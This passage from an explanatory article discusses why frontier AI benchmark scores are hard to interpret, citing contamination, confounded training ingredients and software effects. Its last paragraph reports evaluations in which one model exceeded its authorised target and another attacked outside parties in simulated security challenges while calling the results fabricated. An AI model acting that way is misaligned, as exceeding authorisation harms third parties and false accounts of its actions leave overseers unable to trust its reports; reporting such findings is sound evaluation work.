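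*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concluded, in relation to the older tests, that how well models reason still depends on how much relevant knowledge their training covers, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to 63 per cent in six months, which could reflect much better general reasoning, a great deal of practice on similar games, or both. The companies have not published the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

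Epoch AI's test shows how quickly a problem can stop being new to models. Two newer models did better on it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores provide little evidence about whether they could have invented it. Even with that exposure, neither fully solved the task.

### Too many causes at once

Even if outsiders could rule out contamination, they would not know which ingredient explains a frontier model's success. A system may or may not be large, jointly trained, post-trained and surrounded by helpful software. Nearly all frontier systems now share one of the sixteen possible combinations, so another successful model wouldn't show which ingredient matters. The same problem arises in the controlled tests of coverage, where a network that has seen only red squares can't learn which word means the colour.

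Developers don't try to separate the causes either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Frieder's system combined a compressed model, faster inference, some reinforcement learning and agents that write and test programs. Frieder attributes its high rank to many complementary choices.

A few comparisons vary one factor at a time. Running the same model with different software shows how much the software matters, and on ARC-AGI-3 its effect was very large. The October proofs suggest that a team of agents is often unnecessary. Nobody outside the companies can isolate the effect of size or joint training, because that would mean training a frontier model again with only that factor changed.

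Alignment is the only ingredient that outsiders can partly examine in a finished model. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and reports that it never exceeded its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. Yet Astra attacked outside parties in about a third of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated security challenges, though it usually called the results fabricated. The two tests differ, and neither Astra nor Mythos 5 shows how a model without alignment training would perform. But Astra's intended behaviour carried over to new situations much less dependably than its skill at games, where it reached 99.9 per cent on ones it had never played.
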